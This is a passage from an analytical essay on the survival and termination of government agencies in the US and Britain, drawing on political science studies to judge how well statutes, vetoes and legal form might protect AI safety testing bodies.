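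Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, compiled data on 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 (59%) had been terminated, though the article prints 62%. Herbert Kaufman had earlier counted only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but he left out every agency that was both created and terminated between his two sampling dates, 1923 and 1973.

Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end in any given year as agencies that the executive created. For example, an office with a 6% yearly risk of ending would have a 54% chance of lasting ten years, while one with a 3% risk would have a 74% chance.

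The hazard was also about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began, and about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency. It was highest when an agency's opponents controlled both. Lewis puts the combined increase at 236%, apparently by adding the separate increases. Effects in a Cox model multiply, so the published coefficients imply a hazard almost five times that of an agency whose founders' party still held the House and the presidency under divided government.

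A separate line in the federal budget made no clear difference. This is a slight reason to doubt that a $20 million annual line would secure the US testing centre.

British results agree about legal form but not about changes of government. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) follows 723 public bodies meant to work at arm's length from ministers. The data cover 1985 to 2008 and include 420 terminations.

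| | US agencies (Lewis) | British bodies (Greasley and Hanretty) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Statute: about 50% lower hazard than executive creation | Executive bodies and departments without a minister: 46% lower than advisory bodies |
| Purpose | Not tested | Regulators: 50% lower than bodies that represent users or interest groups |
| Change of government | President from another party: about 67% higher | Greater distance from the founding government's politics: no effect |

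The lack of a British effect is surprising. A new majority in the Commons faces few vetoes, so Greasley and Hanretty had expected governments to often close agencies created by their opponents. They suggest that each party may spare the other's agencies in the hope of similar treatment later, that British governments may not build their preferences into agencies as American ones do, or that agencies may adapt to each new government just enough to protect themselves. If the third explanation is right, a safety body's survival may be a sign of erosion, since a body that gives up its awkward work is less likely to be closed.

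The evidence for this finding is narrower than the sample of 723 bodies suggests. Power changed parties only once in those years, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 1997. The study also measured each government's politics from its budget speeches, which discuss taxes at length but give little indication of whether ministers dislike a particular regulator. It left out Britain's executive agencies, which deliver services. Ministers did tend to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of closure.

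### Protection from the president

Lewis (2004) argues in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that a statute alone does not explain why American agencies last, because a new majority can repeal it. The paper looks for a further cause in features that limit a president's influence, including fixed terms, seats shared between parties, exemption from the White House's budget review, and detailed statutory instructions. Agencies with such features lasted significantly longer.

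Lewis argues that agencies the president cannot steer last longer because they tend to stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, and Congress usually decides whether an agency dies. But fixed terms have protected much less since *Trump v. Slaughter*, so results from 1946 to 1997 probably overstate what a fixed-term clause would do for an AI agency today. Detailed instructions have probably kept more of their value, because a president still needs Congress to change them.

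Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, explain why politicians hesitate to close agencies. A new agency may defy its founders or bungle its task, but closing it is irreversible and replacing it is expensive. High deficits made closure less likely, contrary to the common idea that governments close agencies to save money. The risk of closure was highest about five years after an agency's creation, an age the US testing centre will reach in November 2028.

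This reasoning may also explain why conversion is attractive. A Commerce Secretary who gives the testing centre a new mission avoids most of the drawbacks of closing it and can reverse the decision later.

The effect of legal form may still be smaller than these figures imply. Congress is more likely to write an agency into law if the agency already has supporters, and those supporters would have defended it anyway. Lewis controls for party, war, unemployment and several traits of the agencies, but no control fully measures how popular an agency was when it was created. If a bill for the US centre passed with votes from both parties, it would show support for the centre as well as protect it, and a statistical study could not easily separate the effect of that support from the effect of the law.

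### Do rigid constitutions protect vetoes?

The coding of veto strength assumes that the vetoes themselves will stay in place. Katja Heess tested a similar assumption by comparing 88 veto institutions, such as second chambers, presidential vetoes and the blocking rights of parliamentary minorities, across 38 democracies. If formal barriers determine whether these institutions last, they should be safest where the constitution is hardest to amend. According to *Equilibrium Veto Players* (Ganghof and Eppner, 2016), Heess found "only weak evidence" that they are.

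Finland abolished a minority veto even though its constitution was fairly hard to amend. Until 1987, one-third of its parliament could delay a bill until after the next election. That power ended because everyone whose consent was needed came to want reform. Something similar happened in 2026, when most of the EU AI Act's defenders voted to delay its duties for high-risk AI systems.

Heess's own explanation for which vetoes last is their legitimacy. In *Institutional change of legislative veto points in parliamentary democracies*, Heess argues that a veto needs a special justification, such as serving some further democratic purpose, because it lets a minority overrule a majority. Voters may punish politicians who attack a veto that voters consider justified, or who defend one that voters consider unjustified. Among strong vetoes, legitimacy or its absence was almost enough to account for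 which ones lasted in the long run. The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of traits that nearly always accompany an outcome but does not estimate how much each trait adds. A researcher who knows whether a veto lasted could also easily misjudge how legitimate it was.

Ganghof and Eppner add that a veto can lead to its own removal. They studied 21 democracies from 1955 to 2015, eight of which had a veto that a governing majority could not easily override. Vetoes that seriously hampered lawmaking and the formation of governments were more likely to be weakened or abolished, unless the same parties usually controlled both the government and the veto. Three of the eight countries, Sweden, Finland and Belgium, gave theirs up, though Belgium did so mainly because it was becoming a federation. Eight cases are few, but their conclusion that moderation may help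 a veto last plausibly applies to AI laws too, since a testing body that can delay a release for 60 days will face less opposition than one that can forbid it.

Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, blames badly chosen variables and unsuitable methods for findings that constitutional barriers matter little, and proposes a new index of rigidity for 94 democracies. The two positions are partly compatible, since rigid constitutions may be amended less often overall and still fail to save a particular veto that has lost its defenders. The safer course for a coder is to recheck veto strength every few years and ask whether the people who hold a veto still want to use it.

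### What counting survivors leaves out

Researchers measure survival because it is easy to count. But an agency that has undergone drift or conversion still counts as surviving, and so does one undergoing layering, until the newer body has taken all its work. A survival study would give misleading results for the bodies in this table, in different ways.

| Body | What happened to its work | How a survival study would record it |
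|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Stopped in 1995 | Dead, though its act is still in force |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Most examinations and enforcement stopped | Alive |
| US testing centre | Public reports on American models stopped | Alive, if large enough to be included |
| British AI Security Institute | Mostly continued after a new name and a move | Alive by Lewis's rules, possibly dead by the British ones |
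| British Food Standards Agency | Lost food labelling and authenticity in 2010 | Alive |

The example of the Food Standards Agency comes from Greasley and Hanretty's own account. A Labour government set it up in 2000 after a decade of food scares, and the coalition that took office in 2010 reportedly considered abolishing it. Ministers kept the agency but took back two of its functions. Horse meat was later found in ready meals sold as beef, and Britain's public auditor linked the scandal to those changes.

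The studies also define an agency's death differently. Lewis does not count a simple change of name or the transfer of a whole agency to a new parent. Greasley and Hanretty use a broader definition, because a merger or a new name can wipe out an agency's reputation. Under either definition, the agency's work may continue elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Transportation Department. Berry, Burden and Howell study the survival of federal programmes instead, which is a separate question because a programme can outlive the agency that ran it.

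Few of the bodies in these data resemble an AI safety institute. Lewis leaves out offices too small to be listed in the government's official manual, and Greasley and Hanretty leave out units inside departments. Their results are better evidence of what a statute might add than of the risks an institute faces without one.

A direct test of the two tables would need a different record of each agency. Researchers would score the founding text for veto strength and discretion, then record each year what the agency produced, who instructed it and whether anyone had set up a rival. They would count closure, a new mission and a slow decline in output as separate outcomes, so that a low risk of one could not hide a high risk of another. They could reasonably start with the agencies Lewis collected, because their fates are already known and few coders will remember what happened to most of them.

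Scoring discretion would be the hardest part. Greasley and Hanretty separately sorted the bodies in their study by main purpose into just four categories, and they agreed on only 76% before discussing the rest. Capoccia doubts that anyone can measure discretion reliably except where a rule sets a number, as a minimum wage does. So before anyone builds a larger dataset, two coders should separately score a small batch of mandates. If they often disagree about whether discretion is high or low, the tables cannot give a firm prediction for those agencies, even if the theory is good.
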